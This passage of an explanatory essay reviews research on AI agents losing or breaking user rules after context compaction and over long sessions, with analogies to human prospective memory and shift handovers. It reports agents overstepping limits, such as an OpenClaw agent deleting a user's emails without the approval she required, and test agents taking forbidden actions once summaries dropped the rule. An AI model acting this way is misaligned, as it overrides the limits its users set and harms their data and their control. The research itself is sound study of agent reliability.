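Afterwards, Yue reminded the agent that she had asked it not to act without her approval, and asked whether it remembered. It replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reproduces this exchange. The reply is not evidence that the agent had kept the rule, because her question had just restated it.

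### Twenty summaries of a copied inbox

Wang and colleagues built an inbox of 460 emails, most of them from the archive of the energy company Enron, and gave an agent nearly the same instruction as Yue's. The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and could list, read and delete messages. The emails came to about 157,000 tokens. Once the history passed 100,000 tokens, the scaffold used OpenClaw's summary request to compact it. Scripted messages then told the agent to continue, but none approved a deletion.

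No agent deleted anything before compaction. Afterwards, agents deleted emails in 30 of 100 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had omitted the instruction. In one session, the summary described a request for suggestions as a task to delete promotional email and spam, and the agent deleted ten messages.

Wang and colleagues produced the 100 sessions by continuing each of 20 summaries five times with different phrases, such as "Keep going". Five of the summaries kept the rule, although the summary request had a heading for such rules. Agents deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the rule was missing (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where it survived (8%). These percentages are rough because there were so few summaries. An agent might also be more inclined to start deleting towards the end of the job even without compaction, and the experiment has no uncompacted sessions of the same length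 to check this. But that would not easily explain the gap between the sessions with and without the rule.

For their main test, they wrote 15 constraints covering more kinds of instruction, such as giving measurements in metric units or not opening files in a confidential folder. They put these one at a time into the first user message of histories about 100,000 tokens long: 50 from chats, 50 from agents using tools and 50 from long research tasks. GPT-5.4 judged whether each summary still contained the constraint, and its verdicts matched a person's on all 50 summaries the person checked.

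On average, 17% of the constraints survived. That average covers eight methods of compaction, however, and two of them don't ask a model for a summary at all. One keeps only the last five turns and the other deletes words it rates as unimportant, and neither kept more than 0.4% of the constraints in any setting. The four methods based on downloadable models averaged 9%, and the two based on OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini averaged 50%, so 17% doesn't describe any particular product. These are the results for two of the models with both summary requests:

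| Summariser and request | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's request | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OpenClaw's request | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's request | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, OpenClaw's request | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

GPT-5.4-mini has a larger context window, so its histories were about 220,000 tokens long. Given the same request, the same model kept nearly every rule in research tasks and hardly any in chats. Wang and colleagues made each 100,000-token chat history artificially, by joining about 128 separate conversations. A rule from the first conversation would have had little to do with the last, although it was worded to apply for the rest of the session.

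They also collected 126 constraints that people had written in real software bug reports, along with the records of coding agents that had worked on those bugs. No method kept more than 28.6% of these constraints, so the low figures don't come only from using invented rules. This test did not include GPT-5.4-mini.

Summaries of short histories lost far fewer constraints. With 10,000 tokens of tool use, the best summariser kept about 90% of the constraints. Summaries hardly get longer when histories do. With Anthropic's request, gpt-oss-120b's summaries averaged 672 tokens for a 10,000-token history and 857 for a 100,000-token one. The summary of the longer history has to cover ten times as much material in about the same space, which leaves less room for the rule.

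The rule's position also mattered. With OpenClaw's summary request and long tool-use histories, gpt-oss-120b kept 36% of rules from the first user message, 57% from the middle and 80% from the last. Halving the history raised the figure for the first message to 59% but barely changed the figure for the last. Wang and colleagues conclude that a rule is more likely to survive when it is close to the request for a summary. This is a problem for standing constraints, which people tend to state at the start.

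For six of the constraints, the model also responded freely with tools instead of choosing between two answers. It complied 73% of the time when it had the whole history, including the rule, and 32% of the time when it had only the summary. Without any rule, it behaved as required 28% of the time, so after compaction the rule had almost no effect. Even with the whole history, the model broke the rule in about a quarter of cases, which compaction can't explain.

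### From a missing rule to a broken one

*Governance Decay* tests more directly whether agents obey a rule until a summary omits it. In each simulated session, an early message sets a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. A series of ordinary tasks follows, and then somebody asks the agent to do something that would break the rule. A program, rather than a model, checks whether the agent's final action broke it.

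With the full history, none of the seven models broke any of the nine rules. After one compaction, they broke a rule in 30% of sessions. The rate ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5, with 27 sessions per model. When no rule was stated, the models took the forbidden action 47% of the time, so compaction removed nearly two thirds of the rules' effect.

Agents broke the rule in none of the 90 sessions where the summary kept it, and in 38% of the 315 where the summary omitted it. Some of these sessions contained text planted to interfere with the summary, but excluding them barely changes the result. In 81 sessions with ordinary compaction, agents broke the rule in none of the 18 where it survived and in 40% of the 63 where it didn't.

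This comparison alone can't rule out that some sessions both produce bad summaries and make agents careless. In a smaller experiment that helps address this, GLM-5.1 broke the rule 60% of the time when the summary left it out, but never when the rule was put back into the same summary.

The study then had three models write summaries for one another. The table shows how often the acting model broke the rule, with 15 sessions for each combination:

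| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

*Governance Decay* concludes that the failure rate depends on the summariser and not on the acting model. The summariser's effect is well supported. GLM seemed immune in the main experiment, but it broke the rule in about half of the sessions when another model had written the summary. The paper goes too far in ruling out the acting model, because with DeepSeek's summaries the failure rate ranged from 33% to 93% depending on which model acted. Averaged over the table, the rate ranges from 9% to 60% across summarisers and from 29% to 55% across acting models.

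The result also depends on which software requests the summary. With LangMem, a memory tool that developers can add to their agents, GLM broke the rule in 14 of 20 sessions (70%). The finding that GLM writes good summaries therefore applies only to the request used in the main experiment.

The 30% also depends on the word limit for summaries, which the experiment deliberately set low. As the limit fell from 300 words to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. Real scaffolds allow longer summaries, but they also summarise far longer histories.

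Compaction caused no violations when the rule was in the system message, which the software preserved, but violations rose by 50 percentage points when the same rule came from the user. The increase also depended on the kind of rule. It was 50 points for a company's own policies, such as a spending limit, but only 6 for rules against actions that models tend to refuse anyway, such as deleting a live database. A safety test made up of obviously dangerous requests would therefore miss most of the problem.

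### Ten compactions in a row

Agents on long jobs may compact their history many times. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) followed Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex through such jobs in OpenCode. The agents had to rebuild a command-line program from its documentation and a copy they could run but not read. The first message set three rules against cheating: do not copy the original program, do not use the internet, and write original code.

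OpenCode's summary replaces that first message. The instructions for writing it explicitly include listing constraints that should persist, but the first summary in each run omitted an average of 0.92 of the three rules, and the tenth omitted 1.93. Another model judged which rules each summary still stated. A person who checked 110 summaries mostly agreed with the model, and the disagreements suggest that the true losses are slightly higher.

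If 0.92 of three rules disappear the first time, the loss rate is 31%. Suppose that each compaction independently removed 31% of the rules that were left. The share surviving after *n* compactions would be

0.69ⁿ

and after ten it would be about 2%. In fact about 36% survived.

| Compaction | Rules missing, of 3 | Share surviving | If each compaction lost 31% | If half the rules lost 5% each time and half lost 57% |
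|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.92 | 69% | 69% | 69% |
| 10th | 1.93 | 36% | 2% | 30% |
| 15th | 2.41 | 20% | 0.4% | 23% |
| 30th | 2.65 | 12% | under 0.01% | 11% |

The last column is only an illustration, but it shows that a simple assumption can account for the difference. If some rules are more easily lost than others, the first few compactions delete the fragile ones. Most of the remaining rules are sturdy, so the loss rate falls.

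Some of this unevenness comes from differences between models. Of the three rules, Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 per summary and never omitted all three. GPT-5.4 omitted an average of 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.73, with 80% of GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries containing none of the rules. These averages somewhat exaggerate the difference, because the GPT models usually compacted more often and so produced more late summaries, which are worse for the reasons already given. But both GPT models already omitted more than one rule at the first compaction.

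Losses are probably uneven within a model's own runs as well. Each new summary draws on the previous one. If the first summary lists the internet ban among its instructions, the next can copy that list, so a rule that survives once is likely to survive again. Once a summary omits a rule, later summaries usually won't restore it, because nothing in the remaining text states it.

The mix of runs also changes as the number of compactions rises. With a 160,000-token limit, Claude compacted about 5 times per run, GPT-5.4 about 15 and GPT-5.3-Codex about 28. By the tenth compaction, most of the remaining runs must belong to the models that lose the most rules. This shift lowers the survival rate, so it can't explain why so many rules survived. Few runs reached 30 compactions, so the last row of the table is the least reliable.

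In Salle and colleagues' study, agents rarely broke rules that a summary had omitted. The study excluded runs that had broken a rule before any compaction, and counted violations between one summary and the next. Agents broke 23 of 3,940 omitted rules (0.6%) and 3 of 1,040 that the summary had kept (0.3%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 0.6% is far below the 40% in *Governance Decay*, where every session ended with a request to do the forbidden thing. The lower rate may reflect how seldom ordinary work gives an agent occasion to break a rule. For example, an agent rebuilding a file manager may work for hours without any reason to go online.

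### What a summary is for

Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task. An agent can't continue without knowing which program it is building and which parts are finished, but it can continue without the ban on using the internet, which it needs only to do the task correctly. *Governance Decay* proposes much the same cause, that by the time of the summary a standing rule is old and isn't part of the current step.

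The best evidence that summaries drop users' constraints comes from real work. Salle and colleagues studied 44 coding-agent sessions in which the history had been compacted into a summary at least once. They extracted 269 constraints that users had set and checked which ones appeared in the next summary. The summaries kept 81%. They lost only 6% of the requests for particular features, but 36% of the instructions about how to work, such as pausing for review between phases, and 37% of the limits on what to change.

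With a second judge from another company, the measured total loss was about 25% instead of 19%, but the gap between features and the other two kinds was the same. The overall survival rate is much higher than in Wang and colleagues' experiments. The models that wrote these summaries were probably stronger, and the users' constraints were mostly about the current task.

Task scores also fit this account. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about equally well whether compaction came at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000, even though the lower limit meant several times as many summaries. Salle and colleagues think this is because most of what a summary omits is still in the agent's files. The agent can reread its code to see what the program does so far, but it can't learn from the files that the user wanted a review before the next phase unless somebody wrote that down. So a developer who looks only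 at scores may not notice that the summaries are dropping the user's rules.

Telling the summariser to keep the rules helps a lot, but most are still lost. Wang and colleagues added a sentence to Anthropic's request that told the model to preserve every lasting constraint. In the long chats, the share of constraints kept rose from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for another model. The summariser's instructions therefore seem to explain only part of the loss. The effects of length and position suggest that models also overlook a short sentence in a long text, whatever they are told to look for.

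Repetition may also be part of the explanation. An agent building a search box mentions it in dozens of turns, whereas an agent obeying an order not to touch a file has little reason to mention that file. Wang and colleagues found that constraints survived more often when the user repeated them, with most of the benefit coming from the first ten repetitions. Features may therefore survive partly because they appear so often in the history, rather than because the summariser treats them as more important. The experiments on real sessions can't separate these two explanations.

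### A closer human match: the shift handover

An agent working from an incomplete summary is less like someone who forgets than like a doctor who takes over a ward in the evening. She wasn't there during the day, so she depends on what the outgoing doctor tells her. He may know well that a patient must not eat before a morning operation, but describe only the patient's condition and the next blood test. If she then allows breakfast, her memory hasn't failed, because she never had the information.

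Hospitals have tried to improve handovers by giving them a fixed structure. The best-known scheme is I-PASS, whose letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver. In *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (2014), Starmer, Spector and colleagues tested it with trainee doctors at nine children's hospital programmes in the United States and Canada. They compared admissions from before and after its introduction, 10,740 in total.

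Medical errors fell 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable injuries to patients fell 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3, while unpreventable injuries hardly changed. Doctors included more of the key information in their handovers, which took about as long as before (2.5 minutes per patient instead of 2.4).

The study compared each hospital with its own past and had no randomised control group, so other improvements during those years may account for some of the drop, although the steady rate of unpreventable injuries makes that less likely. Three of the nine hospitals saw no reliable fall in errors. The hospitals also trained their doctors, watched them hand over patients and gave them feedback, so the study can't show how much the headings alone achieved.

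The compaction experiments come closer to isolating the effect of headings, because OpenClaw's compaction request has them and Anthropic's doesn't. With gpt-oss-120b, OpenClaw's request kept about 15 percentage points more of the constraints in tool use and research, but it did slightly worse in chats. GPT-5.4-mini showed the same pattern with larger differences. The two requests differ in other ways too, but a fixed structure seems to help models as it helped doctors. It doesn't guarantee that either will include the important sentence.

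The last step of I-PASS has no equivalent in ordinary compaction. The incoming doctor repeats the main points and asks questions while her colleague is still in the room, so he can notice what she has missed. An agent reads the summary only after the scaffold has removed the history. Salle and colleagues saved the full history to a file and told the agent where to find it, but this did not improve task scores. The file might still help when the agent has some sign that the summary is incomplete. If a handoff before an operation doesn't mention food, the doctor knows enough about surgery to ask. But general knowledge doesn't include a particular user's wish to approve every deletion, so an agent whose summary omits it has little reason to check the file.

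## Actions to do later and things never to do

Tests in *The Missing Boundary* (2026) confirmed that compaction does little harm if the summary repeats the user's rules. But agents also break rules that are still in the context window, and these failures are closer to the lapses that psychologists study.

Most research on prospective memory is about deferred actions, or things to do later, such as buying milk or pressing a key when the word "dog" appears. Many constraints on agents are prohibitions, or things never to do. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) surveys the files in which software projects write rules for coding agents. Of the files with rules about writing tests, 8.1% ban trivial tests and 4.9% ban weakening a test to make it pass. Neither ban requires the agent to act at a particular moment.

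Breaking a ban requires an action, whereas someone can fail to buy milk by doing nothing. So when an agent breaks a ban, something must have prompted the forbidden act. Perhaps the task seemed to call for it, or the model usually works that way.

A ban also offers more chances to fail. The professor passes the shop once on her way home, whereas an agent with access to an inbox could delete something at every step. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, work out what this implies. Suppose that at each opportunity, an agent that has kept the rule so far has at least a probability ε of breaking it. The probability that it breaks the rule within *n* opportunities is then at least

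1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

With a 1% risk at each opportunity, the chance of at least one violation is 63% after 100 opportunities, and it approaches certainty as the opportunities continue. This holds only if the risk doesn't shrink too fast. If it started at 1% and halved each time, the total chance could never exceed 2%.

Some instructions combine a ban with a deferred action. Summer Yue's instruction "don't action until I tell you to" forbade the agent to delete email and required it to stop and wait after making its suggestions.

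### Habit capture

The closest human match to a broken prohibition is habit capture, in which a person who has to depart from a routine slips back into it. The professor who set out for milk and arrived at work made this kind of error, as did the students in Wilson and colleagues' air traffic simulator who went back to the usual H key. A pilot may do the same when a departure route begins like the usual one and then turns a different way, unless the pilot is thinking about the change when the two routes part.

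Language models also acquire habits in training. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports that models followed coding rules more than 99% of the time when the rules matched their defaults. Compliance was 9.3 percentage points lower for rules that went against those defaults, and writing the rules in a different format didn't help. For example, models tend to put styling instructions directly into the code for a web page component, so a rule against this conflicts with a default. The paper also suggests that "use X" is easier for models to follow than "do not use Y", presumably because the ban requires them to suppress something.

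Human experiments on refraining are harder to match with agents. Psychologists have done hundreds of studies of people suppressing a habitual response, such as reading a word when they should name the colour of its letters, but only a few concern intentions. In *Controlling Intentions*, Bugg and Scullin (2013) had 53 students judge whether strings of letters were words and press Q whenever they saw one of two targets, such as "corn" or "dancer". Targets appeared four times in the first block for about half the students and never for the rest. The experimenters then told everyone, in capital letters, that the Q task was finished, and showed the targets ten times in a second block.

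None of the students who had pressed Q in the first block pressed it again, but 56% of those who had never had the chance pressed it at least once. In a second experiment, the figures were 0% and 46%. Another group learned before the first block that the task was cancelled, and 40% of them later pressed Q anyway. This group judged the words faster than students who still expected targets, so they had apparently stopped watching for targets. The target words seem to have triggered the intention even when students weren't watching for them.

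If habit alone caused these errors, we would expect the opposite, since practice should make an action harder to stop. Practice did have that effect in an earlier experiment that Bugg and Scullin describe. Distraction increased errors among people who had responded to a target ten times, but not among those who had responded once. Apparently, both an unfulfilled intention and a strong habit can make people act despite an instruction to stop.

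In all these experiments, people had to stop doing something an experimenter had asked them to do. Most bans given to agents cover actions nobody requested, so the experiments are only a rough guide to such bans.

Another well-known theory is that trying not to think of something, such as a white bear, makes people think of it more. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) looked for traces of forbidden concepts in models' internal activity. Forbidden concepts were much easier to detect than concepts the text never mentioned, but usually harder than concepts it mentioned without forbidding. Naming the thing to avoid therefore keeps it present in the model, but without the full rebound the theory predicts for people.

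### Rules within a single answer

Mittal's study put a formatting rule and extra work in the same prompt, and compared bans with other rules. It used 90 prompts with rules that a program could check, six for each of 15 kinds of rule. The extra work was a trivia question, a multiple-choice question, one or more arithmetic problems, or a news article to summarise. Across three models and more than 8,000 prompts, every kind of extra work lowered compliance. The loss was 2% to 21% according to the abstract, but 1.1 to 19.5 percentage points in the detailed results. A reminder in the prompt recovered most of the lost compliance.

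The averages hide large differences between rules. These are some of the changes in compliance when the extra work was one arithmetic problem, in percentage points:

| Rule | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| End with an exact phrase | −17 | −50 | −17 |
| Write the answer in JSON, a data format | +6 | −17 | −50 |
| Use a set number of bullet points | −12 | −44 | −11 |
| Write everything in capitals | −17 | −17 | −22 |
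| Use no commas | 0 | −11 | 0 |
| Avoid certain words | 0 | 0 | +6 |

Each rule was tested on only six prompts, so single figures are unreliable, but the two bans clearly did better than the other rules in the table. Mittal explains this in terms of human memory. A required ending is a deferred action, and the model writes hundreds of tokens about something else before it is due, whereas a ban on commas applies at every token.

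The rule about capitals counts against this explanation because it also applies to every word, yet compliance with it fell in all three models. The bans may have held up partly because a model has little reason to use the forbidden words when doing arithmetic. That is an inference, and it doesn't explain why the comma ban held up so well, since commas are hard to avoid in any kind of writing.

*Don't Say It!* (2026) also suggests that models can obey a ban for the length of one answer. In the study, models played Taboo, a game in which players describe a word without using certain related words. Google's small Gemma 3 model gave acceptable descriptions 34% of the time when it wasn't told which words to avoid, and 96% to 99% of the time when it was.

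Many of the failures in Mittal's study may not be failures of memory. In one prompt, o4-mini had to write a rap about Alexander the Great, finish the song with "Peace!" and add nothing after it. The prompt then asked for a summary of a news article. The model ended the rap correctly and then wrote the summary, and the checking program counted the summary as a violation. A person might well have written the summary too, because the rule was about the song.

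Mittal examined 187 cases in which a model did a second task correctly but broke a rule that it had kept without that task. In 169 of them, according to the study's category descriptions, the model followed the rule in one part of the answer and dropped it in another. Some of these are plain lapses. In others, the model may have thought the rule covered only the first task, in which case adding the second task made the instruction ambiguous rather than causing the model to forget it.

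Mittal also measured how having a formatting rule to follow affects a model's accuracy on the task itself, which is closer to the drop in performance that Smith found in people who were holding an intention. With a single arithmetic problem in both conditions, the rule lowered the three models' accuracy by 3 to 11 points. It lowered accuracy by 6 to 10 points on multiple-choice questions and by almost nothing on trivia. So following a rule does seem to make models slightly worse at demanding work. The most striking figure, a fall in o4-mini's arithmetic accuracy from 93% to 27%, compares one problem without a rule to three problems with one, and accuracy rose again to 54% with five problems.

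### Rules over a long session

Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, found what looks like the opposite of Mittal's result. An agent investigated a web application that kept timing out. On its second turn, it read a policy file containing eight formatting rules (three requirements and five bans). The user then kept telling it to carry on. On turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25, the user asked for a detailed report on the incident, and a program checked the report against every rule.

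The study covered 12 models and 4,416 runs, usually 30 for each combination of model, turn and setup. Mistral Large 3 followed the ban on bullet points 73% of the time on turn 5 but 33% of the time on turn 16. Over the same turns, it always included the incident number and began with the required status line, and it wrote the required closing tag at least 93% of the time.

Gamage recorded results for individual rules in only four models. This table shows compliance on turn 5 and turn 25 for the three that had trouble:

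| Rule | Mistral Large 3 | Nemotron 120B | Qwen 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begin with a status line | 100% → 100% | 57% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Include the incident number | 100% → 100% | 37% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| End with an audit tag | 100% → 100% | 43% → 87% | 47% → 33% |
| No bullet points | 73% → 20% | 77% → 63% | 60% → 10% |
| No code blocks | 100% → 53% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 93% |
| No headers | 100% → 87% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
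| No first person | 100% → 97% | 100% → 97% | 100% → 93% |
| No "however" | 100% → 100% | 100% → 97% | 100% → 100% |

Gamage concludes that the type of rule determines whether models keep following it, but the table supports a narrower claim. All three models often broke the ban on bullet points, and Mistral also started using code blocks, but the models nearly always kept the other bans. Qwen omitted the required closing tag more than half the time on every turn tested. In a simple average of the rules of each type, Qwen kept its bans slightly better than its requirements throughout. On turn 5, Nemotron kept every ban better than any requirement.

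The fourth model, Gemma 4 31B, broke a rule in only 2 of 363 runs. For the other eight models, the study gives only the share of reports that broke at least one rule, and this share doesn't rise with length for all of them. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini broke a rule in nearly every run from the start, so their rates had little room to rise. GPT-4.1's rate showed no clear trend. Most of these models are now old.

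### Why the bullet points came back

Gamage's main explanation is that the model gives less attention to the policy file as text piles up after it. Attention here means the weight that a model's calculations give to each earlier piece of text. As evidence, the study found that failures increased with the number of tokens, and that the number of turns didn't help predict failures any further. But the study didn't measure attention, and some of its results fit the explanation poorly.

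In half the runs, the agent received 20 extra tool descriptions, about 10,000 tokens in total. If the amount of text were the cause, Mistral should have broken the bullet ban more often in these runs. It did on turn 5, but after that the extra text made no consistent difference, and on turn 25 compliance was 20% with or without it. Gamage also tried neutral text of similar length on two other models. This text reproduced about 38% of the tool descriptions' effect in Gemini 2.5 Flash and none of it in Llama 3.3 70B.

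Work on other tasks raises similar doubts. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined the internals of models told not to use a particular word. The model paid more attention to the forbidden word than to the words "do not" in 90% of failures, but also in 93% of successes, so this pattern didn't distinguish failures from successes. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), agents' success fell as tasks required more dependent steps, and padding the context with extra text did not make the decline steeper. That study measured task completion, though, and rule-keeping may behave differently.

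Another possible explanation is imitation, since models tend to continue the patterns in the text they receive. Each time an agent writes the status line, it adds another example to the history. Obeying a ban on bullet points adds no such example, and if the agent breaks the ban, the history then contains bullet points to copy. Gamage discusses this possibility but thinks it can't explain everything, since compliance with some requirements was unreliable early on.

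Nemotron's results seem to fit imitation well, because all three requirements became more reliable as the session went on. Qwen's closing tag is less clear. Gamage suggests that this rule differs because the tag leaves no visible trace, but the policy required the agent to write it at the end of every response, so it should leave as much trace as the status line. Perhaps Qwen omitted the tag so often in the first few turns that its history contained mostly bad examples to imitate. One could test this directly by replacing the agent's earlier responses with ones that follow every rule and checking whether the ban still fails. Gamage proposes this test but did not run it.

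Habit could also explain why one ban failed and others didn't. The final request was for a clear and detailed technical summary, which models often break into bullet points. Such a summary doesn't need the word "however". But models also tend to put headers in long reports, and the ban on headers mostly held. The study had no runs without the rules, so it can't show how often each model would have done each forbidden thing anyway.

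### How far the two studies disagree

Mittal and Gamage reached opposite conclusions, probably in part because Mittal tested single answers and Gamage tested long sessions. A model writing a single answer has no earlier responses to imitate, and the rule is only a few hundred tokens away. The results also conflict less than the conclusions do.

Models obeyed bans on particular words in both studies. Requirements for the end of an answer were fragile in Mittal's three models and in two of Gamage's four. Rules about bullet points caused trouble in both studies, although Mittal's rule required an exact number of them. In one of Mittal's examples, o4-mini correctly listed three names for a dog, then set out its arithmetic as four more bullet points. Adding those bullets broke "use exactly three bullet points" just as it would have broken "never use bullet points".

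Habit capture, in which the model's usual way of writing leads it to break a rule, may therefore be a better guide to these failures than whether the rule requires a later action or prohibits one. This is an inference from two studies that used different models and only a few rules of each kind. It would be easy to test by giving the same models the same rules in both settings.

### Rules that models can repeat and still break

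*When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (Zhu and Yuan, 2026) looked in seven models for the gap between knowing an instruction and acting on it that laboratory participants show. In each conversation, a user stated one lasting rule, such as a length limit or a role to play, and then asked related questions without repeating it. The researchers tested each model 125 times, after 3, 5, 7, 10 or 12 turns. An answer succeeded only if it followed the rule and dealt properly with the current request.

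When an answer failed, they went back to a copy of the same conversation and asked the model to list its instructions.

| Model | Success overall | After 3 turns | After 12 turns | Failures | Failures where the model could state the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 | – |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.4% | 96% | 100% | 2 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 96.0% | 92% | 96% | 5 | 4 |
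| Qwen3.6-Plus | 95.2% | 92% | 96% | 6 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.4% | 100% | 96% | 7 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.4% | 92% | 88% | 12 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.4% | 64% | 54% | 47 | 43 |

The models could state the rule in 70 of the 79 failures. Gemini accounts for more than half of these failures, but without it the figure is still 27 of 32. This looks a lot like a prospective memory failure, though the rule was still in the text, so a model asked to list its instructions only had to find and copy it.

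The recall figures are also less reliable than they look. In a smaller check with ten conversations per model, Gemini stated the rule correctly in none and Claude in one, although Claude followed the rule in six. In one of these cases Claude refused to state its instructions, so a failure to report a rule doesn't always mean the model has lost it.

The average success rate fell only slightly, from 90.9% after 3 turns to 90.0% after 12. It fell more in longer conversations. In a smaller test with 40 scenarios, GPT-5.4's rate fell from 96% after 12 turns to 82.5% after 50, and DeepSeek-v4-Flash's fell from 100% to 95%.

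In one conversation that Zhu and Yuan describe, the user told GPT-5.4 never to recommend a product above $50. Eight turns later, it recommended headphones that cost $349. In 63% of the failures on conditional rules, the model lost a numerical limit like this one. In another conversation, Gemini had to answer in numbered lists of exactly three items, but wrote an ordinary paragraph and added a further remark. In a third, Claude had to write as a formal Victorian correspondent without contractions. It did so for eight turns, then answered an emotional message with "That's a great point! I totally agree".

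Claude's lapse resembles habit capture, since Claude fell back into the way chatbots usually talk. It also counts somewhat against the idea that models keep following a requirement by imitating their earlier answers, because the conversation already contained eight answers in the right style. The lapse was triggered by an emotional message, and Zhu and Yuan found the same trigger in 71% of the failures they sampled in which a model didn't stay in its role.

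Some failures of this kind happen even when the model remembers the rule. In a test of six models without Gemini, the models could state every numerical rule after 50 turns but followed only 79% of them. All five failures were on rules that required the model to count something in its own answer. A model may remember that it should write 40 words but miscount them.

The study doesn't compare bans with requirements, and its scores by type of rule don't match its overall scores. GPT-5.4-mini scores 98.4% overall, but its scores for the five types average 89%. Exact formats and numbers may still be harder than facts, as the study found, but the sizes of the differences are uncertain.

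When a user withdrew or changed a rule, the models followed the old version in only 1 of 35 tests. The students in Bugg and Scullin's experiments found it hard to stop following an old instruction, but the two results aren't directly comparable, since the students met each old target several times and had to respond quickly. A model also has the withdrawal in its text, right after the rule, and doesn't have to suppress a response triggered by the word "corn".

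### Safety rules and rules in real projects

A misplaced bullet point does no damage, and Gamage acknowledges that nobody had tested whether bans on revealing passwords decay similarly. Shen and colleagues come closer to testing this by giving agents 103 tasks with safety rules, such as getting the user's approval before deleting any email. The agent first worked under the rule. After some unrelated conversation, the user asked it to resume the task. The researchers varied the length of the conversation and whether the new request repeated the rule.

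When the history was long and the request didn't repeat the rule, GPT-5.5 completed the task unsafely in 12.4% of runs. In the other three conditions, including an equally long history with the rule repeated, the figure was 1%. The other four large models broke the rule in 9% to 10% of runs when the history was long and the rule wasn't repeated, and in no more than 6% in any other condition. Qwen3.5-4B, a much smaller model, broke it in 31% of runs with the long history and no repeated rule.

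This is better evidence than the formatting studies provide that long histories weaken the rules people care about, and GPT-5.5 is more recent than any model Gamage tested. But it doesn't settle whether bans fail more easily than deferred actions, because an approval rule contains both. It forbids deleting without approval and requires the agent to ask at the right moment, so an agent that deletes without asking has broken a ban and missed a deferred action.

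There is less evidence from ordinary work. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, collected 621 versions of the rule files that software projects give to coding agents and 6,541 changes agents had made to those projects' code. They wrote programs to check whether the changes followed individual rules. Agents followed the rules more often than not, but compliance split sharply between rules they followed consistently and rules they essentially never followed.

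If agents forgot a rule gradually, they would more likely follow it some of the time, depending on how long they had been working. A rule that agents never follow was probably ineffective from the start, perhaps because it was unclear or went against what the model usually does. Voria and colleagues looked only at the finished changes, so they couldn't see when in a session an agent broke a rule.

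## Reminders, external cues and checks that do not rely on memory

The professor who keeps forgetting the milk could plan the errand more carefully, ask her husband to phone her at the right moment, or leave an empty carton on the car seat. She could also have the milk delivered, so that it arrives whether or not she remembers. Each remedy relies less on her memory than the one before. Similarly, people who use or build agents can word a rule better, repeat it, store it where compaction can't delete it, or have software block whatever the rule forbids.

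### Plans that name their own cue

Psychologists call a plan of the form "if Y happens, I will do X" an implementation intention. The professor would decide "when I see the petrol station, I'll turn off for the shop" instead of "I must get milk". This makes her choose a cue in advance, which the diary keepers in Dismukes's study usually hadn't done.

*The effect of implementation intention on prospective memory* (2015), a meta-analysis of 36 comparisons, found a benefit of 0.445 standard deviations in healthy young adults. This means the average person who forms an implementation intention does better than about two thirds of people who don't. The benefit was larger for older adults (0.68) and when people pictured the plan as well as saying it (0.59). Individual studies of everyday tasks, such as exercising and taking medicine, have reported two- to fourfold improvements, but those are probably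 best cases. *The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children* (Breitwieser and Reinelt, 2026) found a smaller effect of 0.31 across 42 studies, though these covered goals of all kinds, not just remembering.

Young adults who made implementation intentions were somewhat slower at the ongoing task (by 0.224 standard deviations), possibly because they were watching for the cue or just answering more cautiously. Bugg, Scullin and McDaniel reported in 2013 that implementation intentions, which strengthen the link between cue and action, also made people more likely to carry out an intention that no longer applied.

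An agent doesn't choose its own cue, but a user can state one. "Before any command that deletes email, show me the list and wait" names the event that the rule is about, whereas "be careful with my inbox" doesn't. Wang and colleagues tested something related in their compaction experiments. They opened some rules with "For the rest of this session", marked some as important, did both with others, and left the rest plain. These are the shares of rules that gpt-oss-120b's summaries kept in long tool-use histories:

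| Wording of the rule | Anthropic's summary request | OpenClaw's summary request |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 9.1% | 24.4% |
| States how long it applies | 18.5% | 36.3% |
| Marked as important | 22.0% | 38.3% |
| Both | 24.1% | 37.1% |

A few extra words increased survival by half or more, but most of the rules still disappeared. The comparison also doesn't show whether naming a trigger makes an agent more likely to obey a rule that is still in its text. "For the rest of this session" specifies how long a rule lasts, not which event should trigger it, and the table counts only which rules survived, not whether the agent obeyed them.

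### What a reminder has to contain

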